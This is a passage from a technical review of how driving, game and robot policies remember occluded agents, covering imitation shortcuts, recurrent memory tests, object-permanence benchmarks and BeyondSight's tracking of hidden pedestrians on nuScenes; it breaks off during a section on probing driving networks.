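Many CARLA policies learn by copying a program that brakes even for pedestrians the learner's cameras can't detect, such as one hidden behind a van. Whether this teaches anything useful depends on what the learner has seen. If the pedestrian was never in view, nothing in the learner's observations predicts braking at this van rather than another, so the best it can do is slow a little beside all vans, which is anticipation. If she walked behind the van in full view, the earlier images do predict the braking, and a policy that receives them can learn to keep accounting for her after she disappears, which is persistence. A policy that receives only one frame can't make that connection, so the braking is just noise in its training data.

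Nguyen and colleagues rewrote such a demonstrator to ignore moving agents outside the learner's camera view, and called the new version LEAD. Training on the new demonstrations raised TransFuser++'s score from 22.5 to 34.1 on a benchmark of long routes and from 83.6 to 84.9 on a benchmark of short routes. The score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and other infractions. The amount of data was the same and the new demonstrator drove no better than the old one, so the gain came from demonstrations that were easier to copy.

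It is not clear how much of this came from removing reactions to hidden agents, because Nguyen and colleagues tested that change together with others. LEAD also brakes near visible hazards without waiting for a predicted collision, drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and leaves more room for oncoming traffic.

The same repair could harm a policy with memory. A filter based only on the current view would make the demonstrator speed up as soon as the woman disappears behind the van, and the policy would learn to forget her. A better rule would keep every agent the policy's sensors detected in the last several seconds. TransFuser++ has no memory of earlier images, so LEAD's results can't show which rule works better for a policy that does.

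### How much of the past reaches the policy

A network can't learn to use observations it never receives. *Selective Temporal Fusion using Recurrent Attention for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Winje, Wintel and colleagues) adds a recurrent memory to TransFuser++. *Not All History Helps* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces StableDrive, which reuses its own previous plan. The table lists these with other current designs.

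| Policy or benchmark | What it receives from the past | How far back |
|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | Nothing | 0 s |
| TransFuser++ | Nothing | 0 s |
| Five-frame CARLA policy | Camera frames | 0.25 s |
| StableDrive's planner | Its internal planning state from the previous cycle | 0.5 s |
| NAVSIM | Camera images and the car's own states | Up to 1.5 s |
| BEV-Planner | Bird's-eye-view features | Four timesteps |
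| TransFuser++ with added memory | A recurrent set of features | 2 s in training, no fixed limit in use |

Neither the five-frame buffer nor NAVSIM's history covers the 3.6 seconds that the woman spends behind the van.

Winje and colleagues trained the recurrent version of TransFuser++ on sequences of five steps, half a second apart, so no training example penalised it for forgetting something after more than two seconds. It could in principle remember a hidden agent for longer, and may do so in use, but only as a side effect of what it learned over shorter gaps.

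### Causal confusion and copying

A drawback of giving the policy a longer history is that it also makes shortcuts available. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) illustrate this in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* with a camera image that includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy can imitate the recordings almost perfectly by braking when the light is on, but on the road it never starts to brake. They call this causal confusion because the policy treats an effect of braking as its cause.

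Past observations contain many cues that can mislead a policy. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, in which another team trained the same network with and without the car's past path. With the history, the network predicted held-out human driving better but drove worse. It drove about half as far, needed 2.9 interventions instead of 1.3, and had 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4, though the collision counts varied widely.

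A policy can learn the shortcut without a history. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) gave their policy a single image and the current speed. In the training data, a stopped car nearly always stays stopped in the next frame, so the policy learned to link low speed with not accelerating and had trouble setting off again. They called this the inertia problem. To reduce it, they also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image, so that it would rely less on the speed reading.

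Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) identified the most common form of this problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. If the demonstrator's actions change slowly and the policy can infer the last action from recent frames, it can score well by repeating that action. Consider a recording at 20 frames per second in which a car waits 30 seconds at a red light and then drives for 30 seconds. Repeating the last action is correct in 1,199 of 1,200 frames. The one error comes when the light turns green, so a car driven this way never starts moving.

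To measure copying, Wen and colleagues trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine. In all six simulated robot tasks, the network predicted the imitating policy's actions more accurately than the demonstrator's. For a one-legged hopping robot, its error was one-eighth as large for the policy as for the demonstrator. The policy also tended to perform worse in tasks where its actions were more predictable.

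In the van scene, a policy that just repeats its last action could appear to remember the woman. If it was braking when she disappeared, it keeps braking while she is hidden. It would also keep braking if she turned around and walked away in plain view, so a tester needs that second scene as a control.

### How far later work has cured it

Wen and colleagues proposed training a second network to recover the previous action from the policy network's features, while training the features to prevent this. The second network also receives the correct next action, so training only removes information about the previous action that the next one doesn't share. This improved performance on the simulated robots without any further data. However, the method also adds a small penalty for every bit of information that reaches the part of the network that chooses actions. A trace of a hidden pedestrian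 is useful once in many thousands of frames, which might not be enough to outweigh that penalty.

Other methods add recordings of where human demonstrators look, as in *GABRIL* (2025), or ask the demonstrator to label the situations the learner gets into. Such labelling is general but labour-intensive. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reviews these efforts and concludes that each form of the problem has needed its own fix, and that nobody has shown a specialised fix to work on another form.

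Some newer policies instead depend too little on their past actions. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, compared robot policies that output an action directly with diffusion policies, which generate a sequence of actions by gradually removing noise. Both received the history of the last 16 time steps. The direct policies still depended too much on their previous actions, but in the diffusion policies, the link between past and present actions was 10 to 100 times weaker than in the demonstrations.

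Torne and colleagues therefore trained the policy to reconstruct its past actions as well as choose future ones. Success rose to 80% on tasks that require history, where earlier methods had failed entirely. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) used a similar objective with a different network and didn't always get good results from long histories. Its comparison suggests that part of the benefit came from training the image encoder on short histories and then freezing it, which Torne and colleagues had regarded as a way to save computation.

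### Learning the memory before the task

*Remember what you did?* (2026), which introduced a robot policy called CAMP, gives the clearest evidence that training can miss a good solution. In one simulated task, the robot must push a T-shaped block into three goal regions, in any order, without visiting one twice. The current image doesn't show which regions it has already visited. CAMP has a recurrent memory that learns to reconstruct a compressed form of the robot's past actions, and a diffusion policy that uses this memory to choose the next actions.

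| How the policy was trained | Success |
|---|---|
| No memory | 56% |
| Memory and actions together from the start | 66% |
| Memory first, then frozen while the policy learns to act | 80% |
| Memory first, then both together at once | 46% |
| Memory first, frozen for a while, then both together slowly | 94% |

The 66% and 94% policies have the same parts and demonstrations, so the network could hold a much better solution than joint training found. The paper attributes this to the action objective, which pushes the memory towards whatever helps with the next step, so the memory never stores anything for the long term. The 46% result fits this explanation, because a memory that had already learned to store the past stopped being useful when the action objective was applied to it too soon.

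CAMP trains its memory on the policy's own past actions, which Wen and colleagues tried to remove. The two results are compatible because past actions determine what is left to do when a robot has to avoid repeating itself, but merely resemble the next action when a car waits at a light. CAMP also limits what the policy can copy by rounding the memory to one of 128 codes, and without that step the success rate fell to 60%.

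A record of past actions would be a poor substitute for a record of the hidden pedestrian, because it could show that the car had braked near the van but not which way she was walking. A comparable training method for driving would first teach the memory to reconstruct where other agents had been and predict where they are now, then teach the policy to drive.

### Selecting what to keep

In driving, more history has sometimes made results worse. When Liu and colleagues gave StableDrive its own planning state from one, two or four earlier cycles, its average collision rate on nuScenes was 0.66%, 0.83% and 0.87% respectively. Old plans go out of date when the car brakes or sets off again, and the planner may keep following them. With one cycle and a mechanism that controls how much of it is used, the rate fell from 0.85% in their starting design to 0.70%, before they added other improvements.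 This history consists of the planner's own plans, so the result provides little evidence about the value of remembering other agents.

Winje and colleagues' version of TransFuser++ stores features of the scene from the previous step and combines them with the current ones. An optional blank entry lets the network disregard the past. They tested it on short CARLA routes in closed loop, meaning that the policy's actions changed what happened next.

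| TransFuser++ version | Driving score | Emergency braking |
|---|---|---|
| Without memory, retrained by Winje and colleagues | 82.7 | 75.6 |
| With memory | 81.5 | 80.6 |
| With memory and the blank entry | 83.7 | 83.3 |
| Without memory, as its developers reported | 84.2 | 83.3 |

With memory added, the policy scored almost eight points higher on emergency braking than the baseline Winje and colleagues had retrained. But the original policy had reached the same score without memory, so the gain is no larger than the difference between two trainings of the unmodified design. The network directed 50% to 80% of its attention to the blank entry. In one scene, most of the rest went to an approaching car, and the network discarded that information as the car passed. The memory evidently tracked something relevant, but this car was in view. The policy with memory also sometimes stayed still after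 a full stop. Winje and colleagues had not seen this in the original policy, and it may be the inertia problem returning.

### When recurrent networks do form beliefs

There is good evidence that policies learn to remember when forgetting reduces their reward enough. In *Recurrent Networks, Hidden States and Beliefs in Partially Observable Environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) used reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from rewards for its actions instead of from demonstrations. They trained recurrent networks to estimate the value of each action in simulated tasks where the current observation was not enough to choose well. They then measured how much the network's internal state revealed about the correct belief state, using mutual information.

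This mutual information rose as the networks learned, although the training objective did not include beliefs. Networks with higher values also earned more reward. For facts irrelevant to the best action, the mutual information fell during training. The networks therefore learned to encode the part of the belief state that mattered for reward and lost information about the rest.

CAMP shows a similar pattern. During the final stage of training, the memory became more useful even though it kept less of the past: success rose from 80% to 94% while the error in reconstructing past actions rose from 0.35 to 1.46. A driving policy trained this way might reasonably stop tracking a hidden pedestrian who doesn't affect its path, so a probe that failed to find her would not show that the policy forgets pedestrians who do.

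The hidden fact matters repeatedly in these tasks, but not in ordinary driving logs. Developers can raise the share of training spent beside such vans. In the earlier calculation, raising it from one in a thousand to one in ten increases the penalty for having no memory to 0.049, about five times the penalty for the steady speed error. This would not remove the incentive to copy the last action. Nguyen and colleagues suggest closed-loop training, including reinforcement learning, to narrow the remaining gap between their policy and its demonstrator. Under that kind of training, a policy that forgot the woman would sometimes hit her and be penalized for a collision instead of a small error in speed.

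## Memory for hidden things in game and robot policies

A driving policy is rarely penalized for forgetting what it can no longer see, but researchers can build games and robot tasks that penalize forgetting in nearly every episode. These tasks also make it easier to check whether a trained policy uses what it remembers.

### Air hockey without sight of the puck

Fan and Obst (2026), in *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy*, studied a simulated robot arm that defends an air-hockey goal. Every 20 milliseconds, the policy receives the positions of the arm, mallet and puck, but never the puck's velocity, and chooses where to send the mallet. After 100 milliseconds, puck tracking fails for up to 400 milliseconds while the puck keeps sliding.

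Most of the test consists of 90 pairs of shots. In each pair, the two pucks are within 8.1 millimetres of each other when tracking stops, but they came from different directions and are heading for opposite sides of the goal. The puck reading is zero from then on, so the policy's first observation without the puck is identical in both shots. A policy without memory has to make the same first move against both.

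The mallet stays still until tracking stops. If it could move earlier, the arm might already be heading the right way, and even a policy without memory could infer the puck's direction from the arm's position. A car's reduced speed can similarly indicate a hidden pedestrian. Keeping the mallet still rules out this cue only for the first move, because after that the arm's position can differ between the two shots.

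The policy with memory was DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning system that learns a world model and carries a recurrent state from step to step. It saved 99.6% of shots with the puck always visible and 96.9% with 400 milliseconds of lost tracking. A policy without memory fell from 90.7% to 33.3%. Memory doesn't explain the whole gap, because the second policy was trained with a different method, PPO, and was already worse with the puck in view.

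For a closer comparison, Fan and Obst trained small networks to copy the DreamerV3 policy. The networks shared most of their design and training but had different kinds of memory. The table gives their saves on 225 new shots with 400 milliseconds of lost tracking. The 18% and 99% are calculated from the other published figures.

| Memory | All shots | 180 paired shots | 45 other shots |
|---|---|---|---|
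| None | 44.4% | 50.9% | 18% |
| Last ten puck readings | 86.0% | 94.6% | 51.6% |
| Linear recurrent state | 98.3% | 100% | 91.6% |
| Gated recurrent unit | 97.8% | 99% | 91.6% |

Without memory, the network saved about half of the paired shots, as it would if it always stopped one shot of each pair and missed the other.

The ten-reading buffer covers only 200 milliseconds, so it contained no sighting of the puck for the second half of the gap, yet the machine still saved nearly all the paired shots. Fan and Obst could not determine how, but the arm's position may have indicated which side to defend, because the arm had already been moving for 200 milliseconds when the last sighting dropped out of the buffer. If so, a machine with a short buffer can appear to have a longer memory whenever it has time to start reacting.

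### Erasing the memory at the moment of loss

A network with a recurrent state might make good saves without relying on that state, so Fan and Obst tested whether DreamerV3 depended on it. They erased its recurrent state at the moment tracking failed, changed nothing else and let it continue playing. Its save rate fell from 96.0% to 50.2%, a drop of 45.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 38.7 to 52.9).

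The reset shows that the policy was using the information in its state, since otherwise it would have gone on saving shots after that information was removed. A probe could not have shown this, because the part of the network that moves the mallet might ignore information that the probe finds.

Because the reset erases everything at once, it does not show whether the policy relied on the puck's last position, its direction, or both. The last positions in each pair of shots are almost the same, so a policy that remembered only position would have to guess the direction. Saving nearly all of these shots therefore requires some record of how the puck was moving.

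Resetting a network could also hurt its performance by putting it in a condition it never encountered in training. One control is to erase the state while the puck is in full view. Fan and Obst say that this had no effect, but in the comparison they describe, the reset never happened in trials where tracking wasn't lost, so the size of any general damage is unclear. This damage probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because the networks trained without memory did about as badly.

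The same test would work on a driving policy with a recurrent state. A tester would erase the state just after the woman disappears behind the van, and at the same moment in the matching scene where nobody walked there. If the policy drives differently in the two scenes without the reset but identically with it, the difference came from memory. The tester needs both scenes because a reset might make the car brake or speed up for reasons unrelated to her.

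### Why a linear memory was enough

The simplest recurrent network in the study updates its memory with

$$z_t = A z_{t-1} + B_x x_t + B_a a_{t-1} + b$$

where $z_t$ is a list of 64 numbers, $x_t$ is the encoded observation, $a_{t-1}$ is the previous command and $b$ is a constant. $A$ is a diagonal matrix, so each number fades at its own rate while new information adds to it. A gated recurrent unit is more flexible, because what it already holds affects how it stores and discards information. The extra flexibility made no measurable difference to saves when the puck readings were exact.

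A hidden puck slides at almost constant velocity. If $p_0$ is its last visible position and $p_{-1}$ its position one step earlier, then after $k$ hidden steps it is at

$$p_k = p_0 + k\,(p_0 - p_{-1})$$

unless it has hit a wall. The memory only has to preserve a few recent positions. The network that reads the memory is still nonlinear, and can work out bounces and where to send the mallet.

Fading matters little over such a short gap. The slowest traces started training with a timescale of two seconds, and a trace that decays exponentially at that rate keeps 82% of its value after 400 milliseconds. After the woman's 3.6 seconds behind the van, it would keep 17%.

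Fan and Obst expect linear memory to stop being enough when the hidden part of a task can change its behaviour unseen, for instance through an opponent's decisions, but they have not yet tested it on such a task. The van example shows why this is plausible. If the pavement is still empty after four seconds, a correct update sets the probability that the pedestrian kept walking to zero and rescales the other probabilities. A fixed linear update cannot multiply a stored probability by a factor that depends on what the sensors have just detected. But the network that reads the memory might do that calculation from a record of when she disappeared, so linear memory could be enough for more tasks than they expect.

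### Objects in boxes

Some tests require artificial players to remember hidden objects for much longer than the seconds required of infants. In *Towards mental time travel*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2021) placed a player in a simulated room with three identical boxes. An object jumped out of each box in turn and went back inside. The lids then closed, and the player had to face the other way and received an instruction to go to the box that held a particular object.

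The study compared three kinds of memory. HCAM, the study's own design, stores the past in chunks, searches a short summary of each chunk, and then examines only the most relevant chunks in detail. It learned to find the correct object even with a 30-second delay after each object appeared. TransformerXL, which attends to a window of recent steps, stayed near chance on the version with these delays, even after twice as much training. An LSTM, a standard recurrent network, failed to learn even the version without delays.

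Recurrent networks may still be able to hold this information, despite the LSTM's failure. As the robot policy CAMP showed, a network can have enough capacity to remember something but not learn to do so in training. Lampinen and colleagues found that reward alone was not enough for learning on their tasks, so they also trained every network to reconstruct its current image and instruction.

This task requires the player to remember which object is where, but nothing moves once the lids have closed. In 2019, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI included a test with movement in their hide-and-seek experiments. They fixed a player in place, moved objects out of its view to the left or right, and trained it to report how many had gone each way. Players that had first learned hide-and-seek did better on many of the study's tests, but not dramatically. Because the players were trained further on each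 test, their scores measure how quickly they could learn it and are weaker evidence of what they had kept track of while playing.

### Trained players against children

The broadest comparison with people uses Animal-AI, a simulated arena in which a player collects rewards and avoids danger zones. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) describes 900 tasks in ten levels, one of which tests object permanence and working memory. O-PIAAGETS is a much larger collection of tests for object permanence alone.

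Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used three kinds of test from it:

- **Cups:** A reward drops behind one of three walls. The player has to climb the right ramp and cannot go back after a wrong choice.
- **Grid:** A reward falls into one of up to twelve holes, and the player has to drop into the same hole.
- **Chick:** A reward rolls away and, in some versions, the lights go out before it turns left or right. When they come back on, the player has to infer which wall it is behind. The design comes from experiments on day-old chicks.

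Each kind has control versions in which the reward stays visible. These controls separate players that lose track of the reward from players that can't climb a ramp.

Voudouris and colleagues trained ten players, five with PPO and five with DreamerV3, on different selections of tasks. They compared these players with random players, 30 children aged four to seven, and a hand-written program with no memory that walks towards any reward it can see, avoids danger and goes round walls.

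| Tasks passed | Cups, visible | Cups, hidden | Grid, visible | Grid, hidden | Chick, visible | Chick, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random players | 12.5% | 6.7% | 8.7% | 3.3% | 7.2% | 3.1% |
| DreamerV3, trained on visible rewards | 1.2% | 0% | 70.4% | 5.7% | 40.6% | 21.4% |
| DreamerV3, also trained on some hidden rewards | 6.5% | 7.0% | 20.8% | 5.7% | 26.6% | 25.4% |
| Program without memory | 41.8% | 11.5% | 58.0% | 3.9% | 68.4% | 48.6% |
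| Children | 47.2% | 60.8% | 70.8% | 69.2% | 70.8% | 68.2% |

The grid results are the clearest evidence of a memory failure. One DreamerV3 player did as well as the children when it could see the reward in the hole, but passed only 5.7% of tasks when it could not. The cup results are much less informative about memory, because the same player failed almost every task even when it could see the reward.

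Poor general skill also weakens the comparison elsewhere. The DreamerV3 player passed only 18% of the basic tasks, fewer than the random players. The same method kept track of the air-hockey puck, so these results are better evidence about these particular training programmes than about what DreamerV3 can learn.

The hidden chick tasks show why a test needs a baseline without memory. A player can often pass them by searching behind the largest wall. The simple program, which has no memory, passed 48.6% of them, nearly twice the score of the best trained player. Without that comparison, a trained player's score of 25%, against 3% for random movement, would look like evidence of object permanence.

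### Fraudsters

In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) tried to infer a player's abilities from its pattern of successes and failures. To check the method, one team made up results for 30 imaginary players with known strengths and weaknesses, and another team had to work out what those were.

Two of the players were "fraudsters" that always went to where the reward was last seen. This strategy works on the cup and hole tasks, because the reward stays where it vanished. It fails on the chick tasks, because the reward keeps rolling in the dark and a player that heads for its last visible position ends up in lava.

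The fraudsters passed 99% and 94% of all tasks, and the second team wrongly concluded that they had object permanence. Only 36 of the 2,188 tasks were chick tasks with a hidden reward, so a player could fail all 36 and still pass 98% overall. Burden and colleagues conclude that the analysis should give such tasks more weight when a player does well on everything else.

"Fraudster" is slightly harsh, since remembering where something was last visible is still a form of memory. These players lack the ability to update it. A driving policy that kept its estimate of the woman's position at the near end of the van would make the same mistake.

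### Robots, cups and drawers

Many current robot policies are vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Many of them use only the current observation.

*Benchmarking and Enhancing Skill-Level Memory for Partially Observable Robotic Manipulation* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as needing memory if two histories can lead to views that look the same but call for different best actions. A task with a hidden object therefore doesn't need memory if the robot should do the same thing wherever the object is. The paper's simulated benchmark, HIDE, has 15 tasks that involve counting repetitions, recalling earlier scenes or tracking progress.

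Other teams test memory for hidden objects more directly with the shell game, in which the robot has to find an object under one of several cups that have changed places. *Dual-Stream Memory for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a three-swap version on a real robot, along with simulated hidden-object tasks from the RoboMME benchmark. *Memory VAM* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also uses a shell game on a real robot, along with the simulated benchmark LIBERO-Mem. *MIKASA-Robo-MMM* (Volovikov, Nurtayev and colleagues, 2026) tests robots that move around a simulated kitchen and lose sight of things when they turn away or close a drawer.

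| Test | Without memory | Best result with memory |
|---|---|---|
| HIDE, all tasks | 42.9% | 62.9% |
| RoboMME, hidden objects | 17.0% | 29.3% |
| Real shell game, Wang and colleagues | 30.0% | 53.3% |
| Real shell game, Jiang and colleagues | 5.0% | 75.0% |
| LIBERO-Mem | 5.0% | 42.5% |
| MIKASA-Robo-MMM | 1.8% | 10.7% |

Memory helped in every row, but some of the gaps also reflect other factors. In Jiang and colleagues' shell game, the policy without memory succeeded in only 5% of trials, while a robot that reliably lifted one of the three cups at random would succeed in about 33%. The same policy also failed every trial of a task that required it to move a toy just once, so it evidently had problems beyond forgetting where the toy was.

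On HIDE, five standard vision-language-action policies scored between 1.6% and 26.4%, while three other policies without a memory bank scored between 35.7% and 42.9%. Much of the standard policies' shortfall therefore comes from weaker general skill at handling objects. Adding a memory bank to a policy called SAM2Act raised its score from 42.7% to 51.2%, which is a fairer measure of the memory bank's benefit. One of the five recall tasks may not need memory, since SAM2Act passed every trial of it without the memory bank.

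Wang and colleagues' policy remembered its own actions more reliably than it tracked hidden objects. It combines a recurrent summary of the past with a search for relevant earlier images. On a task that required two swings, it succeeded in 93.3% of runs, compared with 6.7% without memory. In the shell game it succeeded in only 40.0%, less than the 53.3% of a simpler method that samples earlier frames at intervals. Each figure comes from 30 runs, too few to rank the methods with confidence, but no method was reliable at the shell game. Wang and colleagues name keeping track of identity through swaps as an unsolved problem.

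An older approach gives every object its own entry. In *Out of Sight, Still in Mind*, Huang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used a video tracker to list the objects a robot had seen, and updated the entries of hidden ones using the predicted effects of the robot's actions. The system scored 0.976 out of 1 at predicting spatial relations, such as one object being inside another, compared with 0.798 for a network that had to keep the history in a general-purpose memory. The system is a planner with separate parts, so the result shows that explicit object entries help, but not that an end-to-end policy would learn to form them.

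A policy's success also depends on which part of it receives the memory. Jiang and colleagues' policy predicts future video and uses the prediction to choose actions. On LIBERO-Mem, it succeeded 7.5% of the time when only the action part had memory, 28.5% when only the video part did, and 42.5% when both did. Memory was of little use to the action part when the video predictions it relied on were made without memory.

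The kitchen tasks were mostly too hard even for policies with memory. All six policies failed all 100 trials on three of the six tasks, including one that asks the robot to reopen a drawer it had closed earlier. These tasks can last several minutes and require the robot to navigate, so Volovikov and colleagues' scores do not separate forgetting from other causes of failure.

### Opponents that choose where to go

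The hidden objects in these tests don't choose where they go. An air-hockey puck keeps moving while hidden, but its last few positions and the walls determine its path. An object in a closed box stays put. In the shell game, the hidden object moves with a cup that the robot can always see, so a policy can succeed by following the cup. By contrast, when a woman walks behind a van, nothing visible moves with her, and what was visible before doesn't determine what she does next.

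Competitive games come closer to testing memory for unseen agents. In hide-and-seek, opponents are out of sight much of the time and choose their own routes, although the counting test used objects instead of opponents. In the strategy games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, a "fog of war" hides enemy units that no friendly unit can see. OpenAI Five, which defeated the Dota 2 world champions in 2019, and AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level at StarCraft II the same year, both had recurrent memory.

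Their victories are weak evidence that they kept track of particular hidden opponents. Over millions of games, a player can learn where enemies usually are at each stage and prepare for an attack from there without remembering any individual unit. Such anticipation may be enough to win most games. A player may also benefit from remembering its own plans.

The air-hockey method would separate these explanations. A tester could build two game positions that give the player the same current view. In one, an enemy unit walked into the fog on the left ten seconds earlier, and in the other, it walked in on the right. A player that had kept track of the unit should defend a different side in each position, and resetting its memory should remove the difference. The tester would need to check that the game's interface doesn't supply last-seen positions and that the player's own units haven't already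 moved in response to the enemy. The enemy should also be free to turn back in the fog, because otherwise a player that always expects it to continue in a straight line would pass.

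## What has been measured inside driving policies

Driving is a harder test of memory than air hockey or the shell game because other road users choose where to go. Studies of the inner workings of driving policies have mostly examined surrounding traffic without analyzing out-of-view agents separately. The main exception is BeyondSight, a driving model trained and scored on agents its sensors could not detect.

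### Labels that leave out hidden agents

The nuScenes recordings include a labelled box around each agent, twice a second. As Papais and colleagues point out, developers usually discard every box that contains no lidar points before they train or score a model. A pedestrian who walks behind a van therefore disappears from the labels as well as from the sensor data. If the model still reports the pedestrian, the usual scoring counts a false detection, so a model can improve its score by omitting the pedestrian.

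Papais and colleagues extended the labels to cover hidden agents and called the result nuScenes-Permanence. They started with 932,000 boxes and added 396,000 from three sources.

| Source of the added boxes | Boxes | Share of added boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Existing labels that developers usually discard | 266,000 | 67% |
| Positions reconstructed between two sightings | 11,000 | 3% |
| Positions projected forward from the last sighting | 119,000 | 30% |

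A smooth path fills each gap between two sightings, matching the agent's position, heading and speed at both ends. When an agent does not reappear before the recording ends, a forecasting network predicts where it went. A simple motion formula is used instead for nearly stationary agents and uncertain forecasts. These estimated positions are used only as training targets and for scoring, never as input to the driving model.

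Because the projected positions may be wrong, the scoring tolerates a larger error the longer an agent has been out of view. The extra allowance is

$$\hat{d} = \alpha t + \beta v t + \gamma a t^2$$

where $t$ is the time out of view, and $v$ and $a$ are the agent's speed and acceleration when last observed. For pedestrians, $\alpha$ is 0.264, $\beta$ is 0.146 and $\gamma$ is 0.177. The woman at the van disappears while walking steadily at 1.4 metres per second, so after four seconds the allowance is 1.9 metres on top of the normal one.

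### Keeping an agent on the list

BeyondSight extends SparseDrive, an end-to-end model that passes object queries from frame to frame. SparseDrive updates the queries from the current images, so those for hidden agents tend to drop out.

BeyondSight splits the update into three stages. The first moves the previous frame's queries forward according to their predicted motion, without using the images. The second compares these queries, and some new ones, with the current images. Training scores the second stage only on observable agents, so it isn't rewarded for detecting agents the images don't show. For each agent, the third stage keeps whichever of the two versions has the higher confidence, refines it, and estimates whether the agent is currently observable.

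When the woman goes behind the van, the second stage should find no sign of her and assign low confidence. The third stage then keeps the first stage's version, so the planner still receives an entry for her.

A correct belief-state update uses empty pavement beyond the van as evidence, but a network that chooses the more confident of two versions has to learn to do so from examples.

The extra stages add less than 5% to the number of parameters and slow the model from 6.1 to 6.0 frames per second. Keeping hidden agents on the list therefore adds little to the model's size or running time, at least in a design that already has a list.

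### New labels and new architecture

Papais and colleagues measured detection by mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a model finds more agents with fewer false alarms. SparseDrive scored 0 on hidden agents. BeyondSight scored 0.249 on hidden agents and 0.421 on observable ones.

BeyondSight differs from SparseDrive in both its labels and its architecture, so the paper also tests the parts by adding them one at a time. Planning error in the table is the average distance between the planned path and the path the human driver took.

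| Model | Hidden agents, old labels | Hidden agents, new labels | Observable agents, new labels | Planning error, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | 0 | 0.021 | 0.403 | 0.61 m |
| With the first stage added | 0 | 0.126 | 0.406 | 0.58 m |
| With the third stage added too | 0 | 0.194 | 0.415 | 0.56 m |
| With further training on hidden agents | not tested | 0.213 | 0.418 | 0.55 m |
| Full BeyondSight | not tested | 0.249 | 0.421 | 0.54 m |

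The added stages left the score at zero when used with the old labels. The new labels alone raised it only to 0.021. Combining the new labels with the added stages raised it to 0.194, more than three-quarters of the full model's score.

The network could thus store a hidden agent but did not learn to report one until training required it. Similarly, the robot policy CAMP could hold a much better memory than ordinary training produced. SparseDrive's result of 0.021 shows that the right training target was not enough either when every query depended on the current images.

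When Papais and colleagues gave BeyondSight a larger image network, its score on the standard nuScenes test rose from 0.427 to 0.506, but its score on hidden agents rose only from 0.249 to 0.274. SparseDrive still scored zero on hidden agents with the larger network.

### What the detection scores leave open

SparseDrive's result of zero shows that it does not usefully report hidden agents, which its training taught it to leave out of its output. Its internal activity may still contain a trace of them, as in V-JEPA 2, where probes detected a hidden ball in the encoder's features even though the predictor did not fill it in. Papais and colleagues did not train a probe on SparseDrive's queries to check.

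SparseDrive's output probably did include at least a few hidden agents, despite the zero. Papais and colleagues also give an error of 0.615 metres for its forecasts of how hidden agents will move, and such an error is normally calculated from agents that the model detected.

BeyondSight's score of 0.249 may also partly reflect agents that count as hidden but are still visible to the cameras. But SparseDrive scored only 0.021 with the same cameras and labels, so camera visibility alone probably explains little of BeyondSight's score.

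A larger problem is that many of the hidden agents BeyondSight predicts do not exist. Papais and colleagues grouped the results by how long each agent had been out of view.

| Time out of view | Hidden agents that the model kept | Reports that matched no hidden agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 s | 62% | 85% |
| 2–4 s | 53% | 89% |
| 4–6 s | 35% | 98% |

The woman spends 3.6 seconds behind the van. BeyondSight would still represent about half of the agents hidden for that long, but it would produce about eight false positives for each true positive. Its outputs come with confidence values, so the planner can give less weight to the doubtful ones. If the planner treated them all as real, the car would keep slowing for people who were not there.

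The projected labels also favour BeyondSight. They come mostly from a forecasting network adapted from SparseDrive, the model that BeyondSight extends, so BeyondSight's forecasts may match the labels partly because both rely on the same assumptions about motion. BeyondSight's forecast error was lower for hidden agents (0.479 metres) than for observable ones (0.625 metres). Since hidden agents are not easier to predict in real traffic, this is probably because many of the labelled ones were parked or followed the smooth paths that the labelling method gave them.

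### Whether the plans improved

Papais and colleagues left SparseDrive's planner unchanged, so any improvement in planning has to come from the information the planner receives. Across the whole test set, planning error fell from 0.61 to 0.54 metres and the collision rate from 0.08% to 0.07%. They also selected 600 samples in which a hidden moving agent would come within 12 metres of the car's planned path in the next four seconds. On these, planning error fell from 0.64 to 0.56 metres and the collision rate from 0.163 to 0.08.

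The halved collision rate is the result most directly relevant to safety, but it is based on very few collisions. If these rates are percentages, like the others in the paper, 0.163% of 600 samples is about one sample and 0.08% is about half of one, which is possible because the rate is averaged over three time horizons. A handful of plans could therefore account for the difference.

The test was also open loop, so it scored the plan on how closely it matched the path of a human driver, who may not have been reacting to the hidden agent. Li and colleagues had found that a network with no camera input could closely match recorded nuScenes paths, so a gain of seven or eight centimetres is weak evidence that the planner takes hidden agents into account. Some of the gain could also have come from better detection of observable agents, which improved alongside detection of hidden ones.

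A more direct test would delete a hidden agent's entry just before the planner receives it and check whether the planned path changes. Papais and colleagues do not report such a test, but another team has altered a policy's internal predictions about other vehicles in a similar way.

### Predictions that come late

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied three networks: one trained by imitation, one trained by reinforcement learning, and SMART, an imitation-trained model that predicts the paths of many vehicles at once. All three received lists of vehicles with details such as position and speed, along with points marking the road layout, instead of camera images. The results therefore concern what a policy does with information about other vehicles once it has it.

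Jeon and colleagues divided the area around the car into 64 squares and trained probes to predict which square another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. They also trained matching probes on the raw inputs, to separate what the network had computed from what a probe could predict directly from the input.

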